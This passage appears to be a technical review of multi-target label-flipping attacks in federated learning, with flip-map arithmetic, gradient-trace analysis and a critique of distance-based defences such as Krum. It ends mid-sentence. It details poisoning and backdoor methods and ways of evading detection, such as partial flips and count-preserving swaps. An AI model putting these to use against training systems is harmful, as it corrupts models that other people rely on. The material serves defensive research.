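# Multi-target label-flipping attacks in federated learning

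## What is a multi-target label flip in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change in the model. A central computer merges these changes into a new shared version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name. The paper came from Google and focused on phones, where data such as photographs and typed messages is private and bulky. Phone users also supply labels through ordinary use. For example, the next word someone types is the correct answer for a model that predicts the next word.

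Because federated learning keeps each participant's data private, it also hides tampering with that data. In a label-flipping attack, a malicious participant relabels its training examples of one class as another, for instance labeling pictures of dogs as cats, and then trains normally. If enough participants do this, the shared model starts to mistake dogs for cats. Most research has studied a single flip of this kind. A multi-target label flip relabels several classes at once, for instance labeling dogs as cats, ships as trucks and deer as birds.

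The participants in federated learning are called *clients*, and the central computer is the *server*. A client's *update* is the change in model parameters that it sends to the server. The *source class* is the true class of the relabelled examples, and the *target class* is the class whose label they receive. A *flip map* assigns each source class its false label, and a flip is multi-target when the map contains more than one source–target pair. An *untargeted class* is neither a source nor a target in the map.

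### One round of federated averaging

The standard way of merging updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Training runs in rounds, often a few hundred of them. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited*, a critical review of the attack literature, divides a round into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients.
2. It sends them the current model, a list of parameters $w_t$.
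3. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples and ends up with new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The client sends the server its update, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
5. The server averages the updates, weighting each client by its number of examples, and adds the average to the model.

With $n$ for the total number of examples held by the chosen clients, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} \;=\; w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k \;=\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k .$$

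The training in step 3 is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The client takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to shift each parameter to lower the model's error on them, shifts all the parameters slightly and goes on to the next batch. It may pass through its data several times before it reports.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters. When the two networks started from the same parameters, the averaged model had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg depends on this, since all the clients in a round start from the same parameters, $w_t$.

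Labels are used only in step 3, and they stay on the client. The server receives the count $n_k$ and a long list of numbers (1,663,370 for the larger of the two digit networks in the FedAvg paper), none of which records how the client labelled a given picture. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex et al., 2020) attributes the vulnerability to the lack of a central authority that can validate the data. The server could ask a client about its labels, but a dishonest client can lie.

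Some systems hide even individual updates from the server. *SpyShield* (Elgharieb, Alexan and colleagues, 2025) describes secure aggregation, in which clients mask their updates cryptographically and the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together, so the server learns only the sum. This protects honest clients from a prying server, but it also prevents the server from using any defence that needs to compare one client's update with another's, such as Krum.

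### What a label does in training

A neural-network classifier turns an image into a list of features $h$, and its output layer, which has one row of weights $v_c$ for each class $c$, turns the features into one score per class, $z_c = v_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

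The model predicts the class with the highest probability. During training, the cross-entropy loss measures the prediction's error as $-\log p_{\text{label}}$, where $p_{\text{label}}$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. If the model gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.9 for dog and 0.05 for cat, the loss under the true label is about 0.1, and training changes the model little. Under the label cat, the loss is about 3.0, and training strongly raises the cat score and lowers the dog score. Because the loss function relies on the label alone for the correct class, a client with flipped labels can push the model the wrong way using ordinary training code.

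### Clients with different data

Clients' data also differ for reasons unrelated to attacks. Many experiments assign training examples to clients at random because this is simple. Each client then holds roughly the same mix of classes, and its loss on average equals the loss over all clients' data. This is the IID (independent and identically distributed) case. Real clients are rarely this similar. One phone may hold mostly photos of dogs and another mostly photos of food. When the class mixes differ, the data have *label skew*.

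Experimenters usually produce label skew with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. *FedLTLib* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning with rare classes, describes the procedure. For each class, experimenters draw a set of shares, one per client, and divide that class's examples accordingly. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how skewed the split is. With a small $\alpha$, some clients may get no examples of a class, while a very large $\alpha$ restores the IID case. Elgharieb and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) use $\alpha = 1$ for the skewed setting in *AntiFLipper*, a study of a defence against multi-target flips. Clients generally end up with unequal amounts of data and therefore unequal weights in FedAvg, so forty per cent of the clients may have more or less than forty per cent of the total weight.

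Label skew and label flipping are statistically different. In label skew, according to *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025), the share of each label $P_i(y)$ varies from client to client, while the distribution of inputs within a label, $P_i(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, a client might have only cat images, but they resemble other clients' cat images. Flipping changes $P_i(x \mid y)$ because some of the images the client labels as cats show dogs. Anyone who could see the data could easily tell the two cases apart, but the server has only the parameters, and both cases can make an update look odd.

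### What the attacker can and cannot do

Tolpegin and colleagues assume that a malicious client can change the training data on its own device but cannot see or change other clients' data. It does not alter the training code, the loss function or the way the server merges updates, and it does not need to know what kind of network it is training. They also assume that the server is honest. The attacker may gain control of clients by adding its own devices, compromising other people's or paying their owners. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) makes the same assumption about the code and adds that only clients with examples of the source class can flip them. Under strong label skew, this may rule out many clients for a given source-target pair. A label map that covers every class avoids this limit because any client with data has examples to relabel.

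Label flipping is therefore a form of *data poisoning*. In *model poisoning*, the malicious client tampers with the update itself. In the random-update attack in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), for example, the client discards its training result and sends Gaussian noise scaled to the size of an honest update. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*, with a composite category for attacks that tamper with both the data and the update. They also describe a client that lies about $n_k$ to gain weight in the average. A client that only flips labels reports $n_k$ truthfully and sends whatever update ordinary training produces from the flipped labels. This helps the defender by limiting what the attacker can send, but the update need not look obviously abnormal, which can make the attack harder to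 detect.

Researchers also commonly distinguish attacks by their aim. Tolpegin and colleagues call an attack targeted if it is meant to cause high error on particular classes, and they note that leaving the other classes alone makes discovery less likely. An *indiscriminate* attack is meant to cause high error on all classes. Many papers call this "untargeted", but this report uses that word only for classes. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead reserves "targeted" for attacks on a small number of chosen samples. It calls indiscriminate attacks "availability" attacks, and simple label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to achieve one.

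Multi-target flips don't fit either scheme very well. A map with two pairs on a ten-class problem is plainly targeted. A map that reassigns all ten classes also directs each error at a chosen label, but if it works, the damage is as broad as that of an indiscriminate attack. The number of classes a map leaves unchanged is more informative than whether the attack is called "targeted" or "indiscriminate".

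### From one pair to a flip map

The simplest rule is the single-pair flip, which changes the source label to the target label in every example that has it and leaves all other examples unchanged. It still dominates the literature. *GShield*, a defence from December 2025, defines its threat as one source class and one target class, much as Tolpegin and colleagues did five years earlier.

A flip map generalises this to a function $f$ from classes to classes that gives an example of class $y$ the label $f(y)$. The flip is multi-target when $f$ changes more than one class.

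*Separate one-way pairs* are several single-pair flips in the same attack, such as dog to cat and ship to truck. Examples from the target classes keep their correct labels, so a malicious client's data labelled "cat" includes both real cats and relabelled dogs.

In a *mutual swap*, two classes exchange labels, so that cats are labelled "dog" and dogs are labelled "cat", for example. Rahman and colleagues swap neighbouring class numbers, from 0 with 1 up to 8 with 9. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the first of these swaps exchanges airplanes with automobiles and the last exchanges ships with trucks.

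*Many sources to one target* sends several classes to the same false label, in the extreme case all of them.

In a *cycle*, the attacker relabels the examples in each class as the next class. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* adds one to each label, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and 9 wraps around to 0.

Shifting labels by a fixed number can produce several cycles instead of one. With $Y$ classes, a shift by $s$ produces $\gcd(s, Y)$ separate cycles, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. *An Adaptive Model Filtering Algorithm Based on Grubbs Test in Federated Learning* adds two to every label on ten-class data, which gives one cycle through the five even classes and another through the five odd ones. Elgharieb and colleagues shift by five, which gives five mutual swaps, such as 6 becoming 1 and 1 becoming 6.

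*Random relabelling* has no fixed map. *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021), which trains a classifier to recognise device models, replaces each label from 1 to 4 with a different one chosen at random. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) classes this as an attack on overall accuracy, on the grounds that unstructured labels make the model unlearn its old behaviour without teaching it any new behaviour.

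### A worked example

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. If they are split equally and at random among 20 clients, each client holds 2,500 images, about 250 per class. If eight malicious clients relabel every dog as a cat, they change about 8 × 250 = 2,000 labels, or about 4% of the training set. If they instead apply five mutual swaps, which cover all ten classes, all 8 × 2,500 = 20,000 of their labels become false, or 40% of the training set. The table gives the same calculation for the other maps.

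| Flip map | Example | False labels | Untargeted classes | Labels on one malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair | 5→3 | 2,000 (4%) | 8 | no 5s, 500 3s, 250 of each other class |
| Three one-way pairs | 0→1, 2→3, 4→5 | 6,000 (12%) | 4 | three labels missing, three doubled |
| Five mutual swaps | 0↔1 up to 8↔9 | 20,000 (40%) | 0 | 250 of each |
| Nine sources to one target | all others→3 | 18,000 (36%) | 0 | 2,500 3s |
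| Cycle | each label plus 1 | 20,000 (40%) | 0 | 250 of each |
| Random relabelling | any other label | 20,000 (40%) | 0 | about 250 of each |

In every row, the eight malicious clients each have 5% of the weight in FedAvg, for a total of 40%. The maps differ in how much of these clients' training teaches the model wrong labels, which is a tenth for the single pair and all of it for the swaps.

As the last column shows, one-way flips distort a client's label counts, and a map with a single target distorts them severely. Swaps and cycles leave the counts unchanged, because each class loses 250 examples and gains 250 others. Even if a server learned how many examples of each label a client held, it could not tell from those counts that all of the client's labels were wrong.

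It also matters where the false labels go. Imagine for a moment that someone pooled all the data. Of the 5,000 dogs, 3,000 would still carry the right label and 2,000 the label cat. For a picture that the model can recognise only as some dog or other, the probabilities with the lowest average cross-entropy are then 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. Random relabelling gets just as many dogs wrong but scatters them over nine classes, about 222 to each, and the nearest rival to 0.6 is about 0.04. A fixed map concentrates the error on one competitor. (This is a guide only, since FedAvg averages models that clients trained separately, which is a different thing from training on pooled data.)

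If eight malicious clients with 250 dog examples each share the label map dog→cat, 2,000 dogs get the same false label. If each client picks a different target, the total number of false labels is the same, but no wrong class gets more than 250. Attackers with different maps therefore partly cancel each other out instead of reinforcing one another. Any experiment on multi-target flips has to specify whether all malicious clients use the same map, but many descriptions don't.

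A client can also make a *partial* flip, relabeling only a fraction of the examples in its source classes, instead of a *full* flip, which relabels all of them. The 2021 device-identification study poisons 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a malicious client's data, since an attacker may leave some of it clean to escape notice. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, treat the fraction as a flip probability for one source–target pair, with 1 as the full flip. They find that semantic damage grows linearly with the effective strength of the poisoning, while deviation from the true target distribution grows only quadratically, so a weak attack would do harm out of proportion to the deviation it causes. Their models generate images, so the result is at most weak evidence about classifiers.

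Going from the full dog→cat flip to five full swaps attacks more classes, but it also produces ten times as many false labels. A study that compares only those two settings cannot separate the effect of attacking more classes from the effect of poisoning more data. Partial flips can keep the number of false labels the same. If the eight clients apply the five swaps to only a tenth of their images, they produce 2,000 false labels, as many as the full dog→cat flip.

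In the example, all 20 clients take part in every round. Many experiments instead sample clients each round, and Tolpegin and colleagues pick five out of 50. The share of attackers then varies from round to round, and the Grubbs-test paper criticises defences that always keep a fixed number of updates for this reason. If 20 of the 50 clients are malicious and five are drawn at random, attackers hold a majority in about 31% of rounds, even though they make up only 40% of all clients.

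### Measuring the damage and the defence

Overall accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly. It is a poor measure of the damage from a single-pair flip. If ten classes are equally common and the model goes from labeling 70% of one class correctly to labeling none of it correctly, overall accuracy falls by only seven points. *Class recall*, the share of test examples of a class that the model labels correctly, measures this loss directly. A map with many pairs is easier to detect from overall accuracy because the losses add up across classes.

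The *attack success rate* is narrower than lost recall. It is the share of relevant test examples that receive the label the attacker assigned, so a dog misclassified as a horse lowers recall for dogs but doesn't add to the success of dog→cat. The denominator needs stating every time because it varies with the attack. For one pair it is normally all test examples of the source class, and for five swaps on CIFAR-10 it is the whole test set. The rate is also above zero without any attack. Tolpegin and colleagues' federated CIFAR-10 model, trained without an attack, labelled 200 test dogs as cats and 16 airplanes as birds. Each class has 1,000 test images, so the success rate for dog→cat starts at 20%.

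For a defence that excludes clients, the *detection rate* is the share of attackers it excludes, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of honest clients it excludes. If a defence excludes ten of the 20 clients in the example and seven of those ten are attackers, its detection rate is 87.5% (seven of eight) and its false-positive rate is 25% (three of twelve). False positives can do harm under label skew, because an excluded honest client may have been one of the few with examples of a rare class.

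### Names in use and neighbouring subjects

The terminology is inconsistent. Rahman and colleagues' term, "multi-class label-flipping", is reasonable but ambiguous, because "multi-class" ordinarily describes any classifier with more than two classes, and a single dog→cat flip on CIFAR-10 also attacks a multi-class classifier. "Cyclic" covers both the shift by one, which is a real cycle through all the classes, and Elgharieb and colleagues' shift by five, which swaps classes in pairs. The Grubbs-test paper uses just "label-flipping" for a map that changes every class. Anyone comparing results therefore has to look up the rule behind each attack.

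"Multi-label flipping" is the most misleading of these names, because multi-label classification is an established, separate field in which one example carries several labels at once. A photograph might be labeled both "beach" and "dog", for instance. Attackers can corrupt such labels too, for example by deleting one. In a multi-target flip, each example has exactly one label before the attack and one after it, and "multi" refers to the classes in the map.

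Backdoor attacks are more closely related to multi-target label flipping. They train the model to respond to a trigger, which NIST describes as a particular pattern in the input, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model gives inputs with the trigger the attacker's label, while the attacker usually wants it to behave normally on everything else. In *MulDoor*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) plant several kinds of trigger in one federated model, each of which causes the model to output its own target label, and use a training method that keeps the triggers from interfering with each other. In *Infighting in the Dark*, Li (2025) presents Mirage, an attack for cases where separate attackers, without coordinating, each want a different target label. Their backdoors tend to conflict, a problem similar to that of label flippers with different maps. Mirage reaches an average attack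 success rate above 97%, but this is measured on inputs with a trigger, so it isn't comparable to a success rate for label flipping, which is measured on ordinary test images.

The distinction between label flips and backdoors is not always clear. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* lists the single-pair flip among its backdoors, as a "label flip backdoor", but also notes that the flip acts on the source class like an untargeted attack. The same paper includes an "edge case" backdoor that labels pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The airline's livery serves as the trigger, in place of an added patch, and other airplanes should still be classified correctly. A label flip relabels examples based only on their class, so it affects ordinary inputs, and a server with a clean, correctly labelled test set can look for it in the recall of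 each class. A backdoor could pass that same test undetected, because the test images would not contain the trigger.

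## What trace does flipping several classes leave in a client's update?

A false label changes an update most directly in the output layer, in the rows of the two classes involved. For a single training step, simple algebra gives the exact size of that change under any flip map. Clients usually take many steps before they report, so the result is only approximate for real updates. The most detailed measurement of a real update covers one pair of classes. It matches the calculated change fairly well in the output layer but is hard to interpret for the model as a whole.

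### The error on one picture

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The label is written as a "one-hot" list $y$, with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score $z_c$ is then $p_c - y_c$, the predicted probability minus the label. This is the *output-layer error*. The gradient for the row of weights $v_c$ is this error times the features $h$. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the version for a batch, which is the average of $(p_c - y_c)\,h$ over its examples.

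Take the earlier picture of a dog, with probabilities of 0.9 for dog and 0.05 for cat. Under the true label, the error is −0.1 for dog and +0.05 for cat. Under the label cat, it is +0.9 for dog and −0.95 for cat. The dog error has gone up by exactly 1, the cat error has gone down by exactly 1, and the errors for the other eight classes are the same as before. In general, with $e_s$ for the list that has its 1 at the source class and $e_t$ for the one that has it at the target class, relabelling changes the error by

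$$(p - e_t) - (p - e_s) \;=\; e_s - e_t .$$

The probabilities cancel, so the change is the same for an untrained model and a nearly perfect one. Since training moves against the gradient, the false label moves the dog row away from this picture's features and the cat row towards them. Rahman and colleagues describe the same effect in words for their multi-target flip, and expect it to oppose the changes that honest clients with the same classes make.

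### From one picture to a client's whole data set

Averaging over the client's data gives the shift in its gradient. Let $q$ be the share of the client's examples that it relabels from $s$ to $t$, and let $\mu_s$ be the average of the features (the mean activation) over those examples. Then

$$\text{row } s \text{ shifts by } +q\,\mu_s, \qquad \text{row } t \text{ shifts by } -q\,\mu_s,$$

and the biases of the two rows shift by $+q$ and $-q$. The other rows don't change. To measure the whole shift in the weights, square all its entries, add them up and take the square root. This is the *norm*, or length, of the shift, and for one pair it is $\sqrt{2}\,q$ times the length of $\mu_s$.

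In the CIFAR-10 example with 20 clients, a tenth of each client's pictures are dogs, so flipping every dog label to cat gives $q = 0.1$. If every class has a mean activation of length $m$, the shift is $0.141m$.

### Several pairs at once

Separate one-way pairs, such as 0→1 and 2→3, use different rows. Their shifts therefore add like the sides of a right-angled triangle, and $K$ full flips have a combined length of

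$$\sqrt{K}\times 0.141m .$$

Flipping five pairs leaves a trace of length $0.316m$. That is only about 2.2 times as long as the trace from one pair, even though the client has five times as many false labels.

If the client instead uses partial flips, spreading 250 false labels (10% of its data) evenly over five pairs, each pair has $q = 0.02$ and the total shift falls to $0.063m$. This is less than half the trace of the single full flip, but the attack on each class is also weaker. Only 50 of the client's 250 dogs are labelled cat, and the other 200 still train the model to recognise dogs. The effect of attacking more classes on the trace therefore depends on whether the number of false labels also increases. The trace grows as $\sqrt{K}$ with full flips, but shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ when a fixed number of false labels is spread evenly over the pairs.

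When a map sends several classes to one target, each source row still shifts by its own $q\,\mu_s$, but the target row takes all of the opposite shifts, $-q$ times the sum of the source classes' mean activations. The length of that sum depends on how closely the means align. The cosine of the angle between two means measures this, and is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the features that enter the output layer are never negative, so the cosine can't be negative either. The source classes' contributions to the target row therefore never cancel, and whatever the means have in common adds up.

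With nine full source classes and a cosine of 0.5 between any two means, the target row shifts by $0.671m$ and each source row by $0.1m$. The target row accounts for 83% of the squared length of the trace. Spreading a fixed number of false labels over more source classes doesn't reduce the target row's shift much. If a client takes 2% of its data from each of five classes and gives all of it the same false label, the target row still shifts by $0.077m$, compared with $0.02m$ in each target row if each class gets a different false label.

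In a mutual swap, each of the two rows loses one class's examples and gains the other's. Row $s$ shifts by $q(\mu_s - \mu_t)$ and row $t$ by the negative of that. The part the two means share cancels, so swapping classes with similar features leaves a smaller trace than swapping very different ones. The bias shifts cancel completely because a swap leaves the label counts unchanged.

The table shows the formulas applied to a client with ten balanced classes. The client relabels every example of each source class unless otherwise noted.

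| Flip map | False labels on the client | Shift if class means are at right angles | Shift if their cosine is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 10% | 0.141m | 0.141m |
| Five one-way pairs | 50% | 0.316m | 0.316m |
| Five one-way pairs, 2% of the data each | 10% | 0.063m | 0.063m |
| Five sources to one target | 50% | 0.316m | 0.447m |
| Nine sources to one target | 90% | 0.424m | 0.735m |
| Five mutual swaps | 100% | 0.447m | 0.316m |
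| Cycle through all classes | 100% | 0.447m | 0.316m |
| Random relabelling | 100% | 0.333m | 0.236m |

The number of false labels is a poor predictor of the trace's length. At a cosine of 0.5, five swaps falsify every label on the client and five one-way pairs falsify half, but both shift the gradient equally far. Random relabelling leaves a shorter trace than a fixed swap because each row receives a mixture of nine other classes, whose differences partly average out.

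### How large is the trace compared with ordinary training?

How noticeable a shift of $0.141m$ is depends on the gradient an honest client would send. An untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so an honest client's gradient for row $c$ is 0.1 times the difference between the client's overall mean activation and $\mu_c$. If the class means are at right angles to each other, the ten rows together have a length of $0.3m$, about twice the shift from a single full flip.

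The shift that false labels cause in a client's update should stand out more as the model improves. Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, track the probability that a model gives to a wrong class, which they call its erroneous confidence. This probability starts near one divided by the number of classes and approaches zero as accuracy rises. The honest gradient shrinks with it, but the shift from the false labels isn't multiplied by this probability.

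If the attack is working, honest clients also have large gradients in the rows for the flipped classes, because their correct labels now disagree with the shared model. Suppose the model has come to give dogs a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. An honest client's error on a dog is then −0.4 in the dog row and +0.4 in the cat row, while a flipping client's is +0.6 and −0.6. The errors still differ by exactly 1 in each row, but both clients have large gradients there, so identifying the attacker takes the gradient's direction as well as its size. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* plots gradient norms over training with 10% and 30% attackers, and the source and target rows kept larger gradients than the other rows throughout. These experiments used single-pair flips, on MNIST handwritten digits with IID data and on CIFAR-10 with label skew.

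Label skew also leaves a trace in the output layer. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses it to estimate how skewed a client's data are, based on the change in the client's output-layer biases over several local epochs (passes through the client's data). In a single step, the bias gradient for a class is the average probability the model gives that class minus the share of the client's examples that carry its label. A client that has relabelled all its dogs as cats has the same label counts as an honest client with no dogs and twice the usual number of cats. If the model is untrained and gives every class a probability of 0.1, the two clients also have the same bias gradients.

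The weights can still distinguish the two clients, because half of the flipping client's "cats" have the features of dogs. A good model also helps, because it predicts the honest client's labels correctly and leaves almost no bias gradient, while the flipping client's biases are off by about 0.1 in each of the two rows. But with mutual swaps of balanced classes, the biases show no trace of the flipping in the first step, however good the model is, so a server would have to look at the weights.

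### After the first step

The analysis so far covers a single step, with the honest and poisoned versions of a client starting from the same parameters. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, each client makes three passes through 2,500 images in batches of 32, or about 237 steps, before sending its update. From the second step on, the two versions have different parameters, so their probabilities and features also differ and no longer cancel.

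As the client learns to call its dogs cats, its error under the false labels falls and each further step shifts the model less, so the total trace is less than 237 times the first shift. In a full swap, the client could exchange the dog and cat rows of the output layer, biases included, and the model would then fit the swapped labels exactly as well as it fitted the true ones before. Training may not take that route, since it can also change the earlier layers, but the exchange shows that an output layer need not move very far to absorb a complete swap. The five swaps that cover CIFAR-10 would require five such exchanges in separate pairs of rows, so if the rows are about equally far apart, the distance again grows as $\sqrt{K}$.

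Chen and Vikalo faced the same difficulty in working backwards from the changes in a client's output-layer biases to the number of examples of each label it used. For one step, the expected change is a weighted sum of the label counts, so the server can solve for the counts. Over several epochs, the weights in that sum change as the client trains. The server can estimate them for the first and last models but never sees the models in between. Chen and Vikalo warn that simple interpolation may be highly inaccurate because the change is not linear, so they simulate the missing stages instead. They also point out that updates are generally not proportional to the gradient when clients add extra terms to the loss or use optimisers other than plain stochastic gradient descent. This caveat also applies to most experiments on label flipping, because they use momentum, which carries part of each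 step over into the next.

### A measurement on ResNet-18

The 2022 paper *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* directly tests how label flipping changes a client's update, but only for one pair of classes. Its journal version, *LFighter* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024), shares its name with a defence based on the output layer. In the test, one of 20 clients with IID CIFAR-10 data trained a ResNet-18 honestly, then relabelled its cats as dogs and trained again. The table compares the two updates by their norms and by the angle between them. An angle of 0° means the updates point in the same direction, and an angle over 90° means they partly oppose each other.

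| Part of the update | Norm, honest | Norm, flipped | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Cat and dog rows | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other eight rows | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

In the output layer, the change is close to what the one-step algebra suggests, even after hundreds of steps with momentum. The flip made the update to the cat and dog rows nearly three times as long and rotated it by more than 90 degrees, while the other eight rows changed much less. Calculated from the norms and angles, the difference between the updates with and without the flip has a length of about 77 in the cat and dog rows and 22 in the other eight. The cat and dog rows therefore account for roughly 93% of the squared difference, compared with 100% in the algebra.

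The figures are not fully consistent, though. The squared norms of the two groups of rows should add up to the squared norm of the layer. For the honest update they give 60.0 instead of 72.94, and for the flipped one 92.2 instead of 100.23. The group angles also imply about 59° for the layer rather than 69°. The pattern is much larger than these gaps, but the second decimal places mean little.

A more serious limitation is that the table compares a client's poisoned update with the same client's honest one, which a server never has. The server can only compare it with updates from other clients, whose honest updates also differ from one another, and the table doesn't include the angle between two honest clients. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) examined 20 ResNet-18 updates, four of them from clients that had relabelled dogs as cats. Even with IID data, the raw output-layer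 gradients of honest and malicious clients had such similar norms and angles to the group's centre that they were hard to tell apart. Principal component analysis, which reduces each gradient to the few directions in which the group varies most, separated them clearly. With label skew ($\alpha = 1$), it no longer did, and only a comparison based on the similarities between clients separated them. A 69° change in one client's output layer is therefore a real trace, but it may not stand out among the other clients' updates.

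A multi-target flip would change the contrast in the table. Five mutual swaps affect all ten rows, so a server would have no untouched rows to use as a reference. The attack of Rahman and colleagues is of this kind, but they report detection rates and not a breakdown by row, so no direct measurement supports the $\sqrt{K}$ rule here.

### What does the whole-model vector contain?

Taken at face value, the table's 0.41° for the whole model means that a flip barely changes the direction of the update as a whole. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer give reasons to expect some dilution of the flip's effect: early layers mostly extract features that all classes share, many parameters are redundant, and the effect mixes with that of unrelated classes as it passes back to earlier layers. The small size of the output layer also suggests dilution. By Rahman and colleagues' count, that layer has 5,130 of ResNet-18's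 11.2 million parameters, and two of its rows have only 1,026.

But the norm of 351,123 is suspiciously large. The 2022 paper defines a gradient as the change in the parameters divided by the learning rate, which was 0.01, so this norm corresponds to a parameter change of about 3,511. Across 11.2 million parameters, each would typically have moved by about 1 in a single round. The same calculation gives about 0.01 per parameter in the output layer, and the trained weights in the rest of the network are unlikely to have moved a hundred times as far.

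A likely explanation is that the vector includes numbers that gradient descent doesn't train. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a layer by their mean and variance. Guerraoui, Pinot and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning*, explain that each such layer keeps a running mean and variance, which a fixed averaging rule updates after each batch. In straightforward federated implementations, clients send these statistics to the server along with the weights, and the server averages them. Labels affect the statistics only indirectly, by changing the weights of earlier layers. An honest and a poisoned version of the same client would therefore have nearly the same statistics. If these numbers are large, they could dominate the norm and shrink the angle to almost zero.

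The arithmetic makes this explanation plausible. ResNet-18 has 9,600 running statistics, which would typically each have to change by about 36 to produce the norm by themselves, and that is a lot. PyTorch, which the experiment used, also stores a count of processed batches in each of the network's 20 normalisation layers. Each count rises by about 237 in a round, so if the counts were in the vector, they would contribute around 106,000 to the norm after division by the learning rate. The paper doesn't specify what "whole" includes, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

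The angle depends on this. The two whole-model vectors differ by about 2,500, roughly 25 times the difference in the output layer. If the trained weights had moved about as far per parameter as the output layer did, their update would have a norm of roughly 3,400, and two vectors of that size that differ by 2,500 are tens of degrees apart. Some of the 2,500 may come from the statistics or from a different order of batches, so this isn't an estimate of the true angle, but it does make 0.41° weak evidence that the flip leaves no trace outside the output layer.

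The paper's plots of many clients don't settle the question either. With a digit network of about 22,000 parameters, honest and malicious updates separated even when the plots used the whole update. With ResNet-18, they separated in the output layer but not in the whole update. The paper attributes this difference to model size. But Rahman and colleagues note that their own digit network, which is about the same size, has no batch normalisation. If the same is true of this one, the two cases differ in batch normalisation as well as size. Repeating the whole-model comparison with only the trained parameters would distinguish between the two explanations. The difference between trained parameters and batch-normalisation statistics also matters for defences in practice. The ResNet-18 upload that Rahman and colleagues report is 44,764,968 bytes, exactly the size of the weights plus the 9,600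 statistics. They had to run one existing defence in two versions because its reference code rescaled the statistics together with the weights.

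## When do distance-based defences miss the attackers?

A label flip changes a client's update, but honest updates also differ from one another. Distance-based defences try to separate the two kinds of difference by comparing the updates with each other. They don't need labelled data at the server or extra reports from the clients, and papers on new attacks routinely test against them. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) counted the defences evaluated in papers on backdoor attacks and found Krum in eight and FoolsGold in six.

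Most of these defences treat an update as suspicious when it lies far from the others. This works if honest updates lie close together. If clients hold different mixes of classes, honest updates spread out, and attackers' updates can lie nearer the middle of the group than some honest ones.

### How the rules work

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, introduced Krum. They first proved that no linear combination of the updates, such as FedAvg's weighted average, tolerates even one client that sends arbitrary numbers. Such a client can offset everyone else's updates and so dictate the total. (The literature calls clients of this kind *Byzantine*. A label flipper is weaker, because ordinary training determines what it sends.)

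Krum avoids averaging by selecting a single update. Suppose $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious. The server measures the distance between every pair of updates and gives update $\Delta_i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the shared model. Because this throws away the work of all the other clients, practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. A common choice for $m$ is $n-f$, the presumed number of honest clients. Both rules need an estimate of $f$. Their weak point is that a low score only shows that an update has close neighbours, and attackers who train on the same false labels can be each other's neighbours.

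Two other rules handle each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle of the clients' values. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of the *trimmed mean* that drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values and averages the rest. As long as honest clients are in the majority, attackers cannot push the median beyond the range of honest values, but they can push it towards the edge. With 20 clients and eight attackers whose values are all higher than the honest ones, the median falls between the tenth and eleventh of the twelve honest values. The wider the honest values spread, the further this median is from their average.

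*Centred clipping* excludes no one. The server starts from a guess $v$ of the average update and shortens each update's difference from $v$ to at most a length $\tau$ before averaging:

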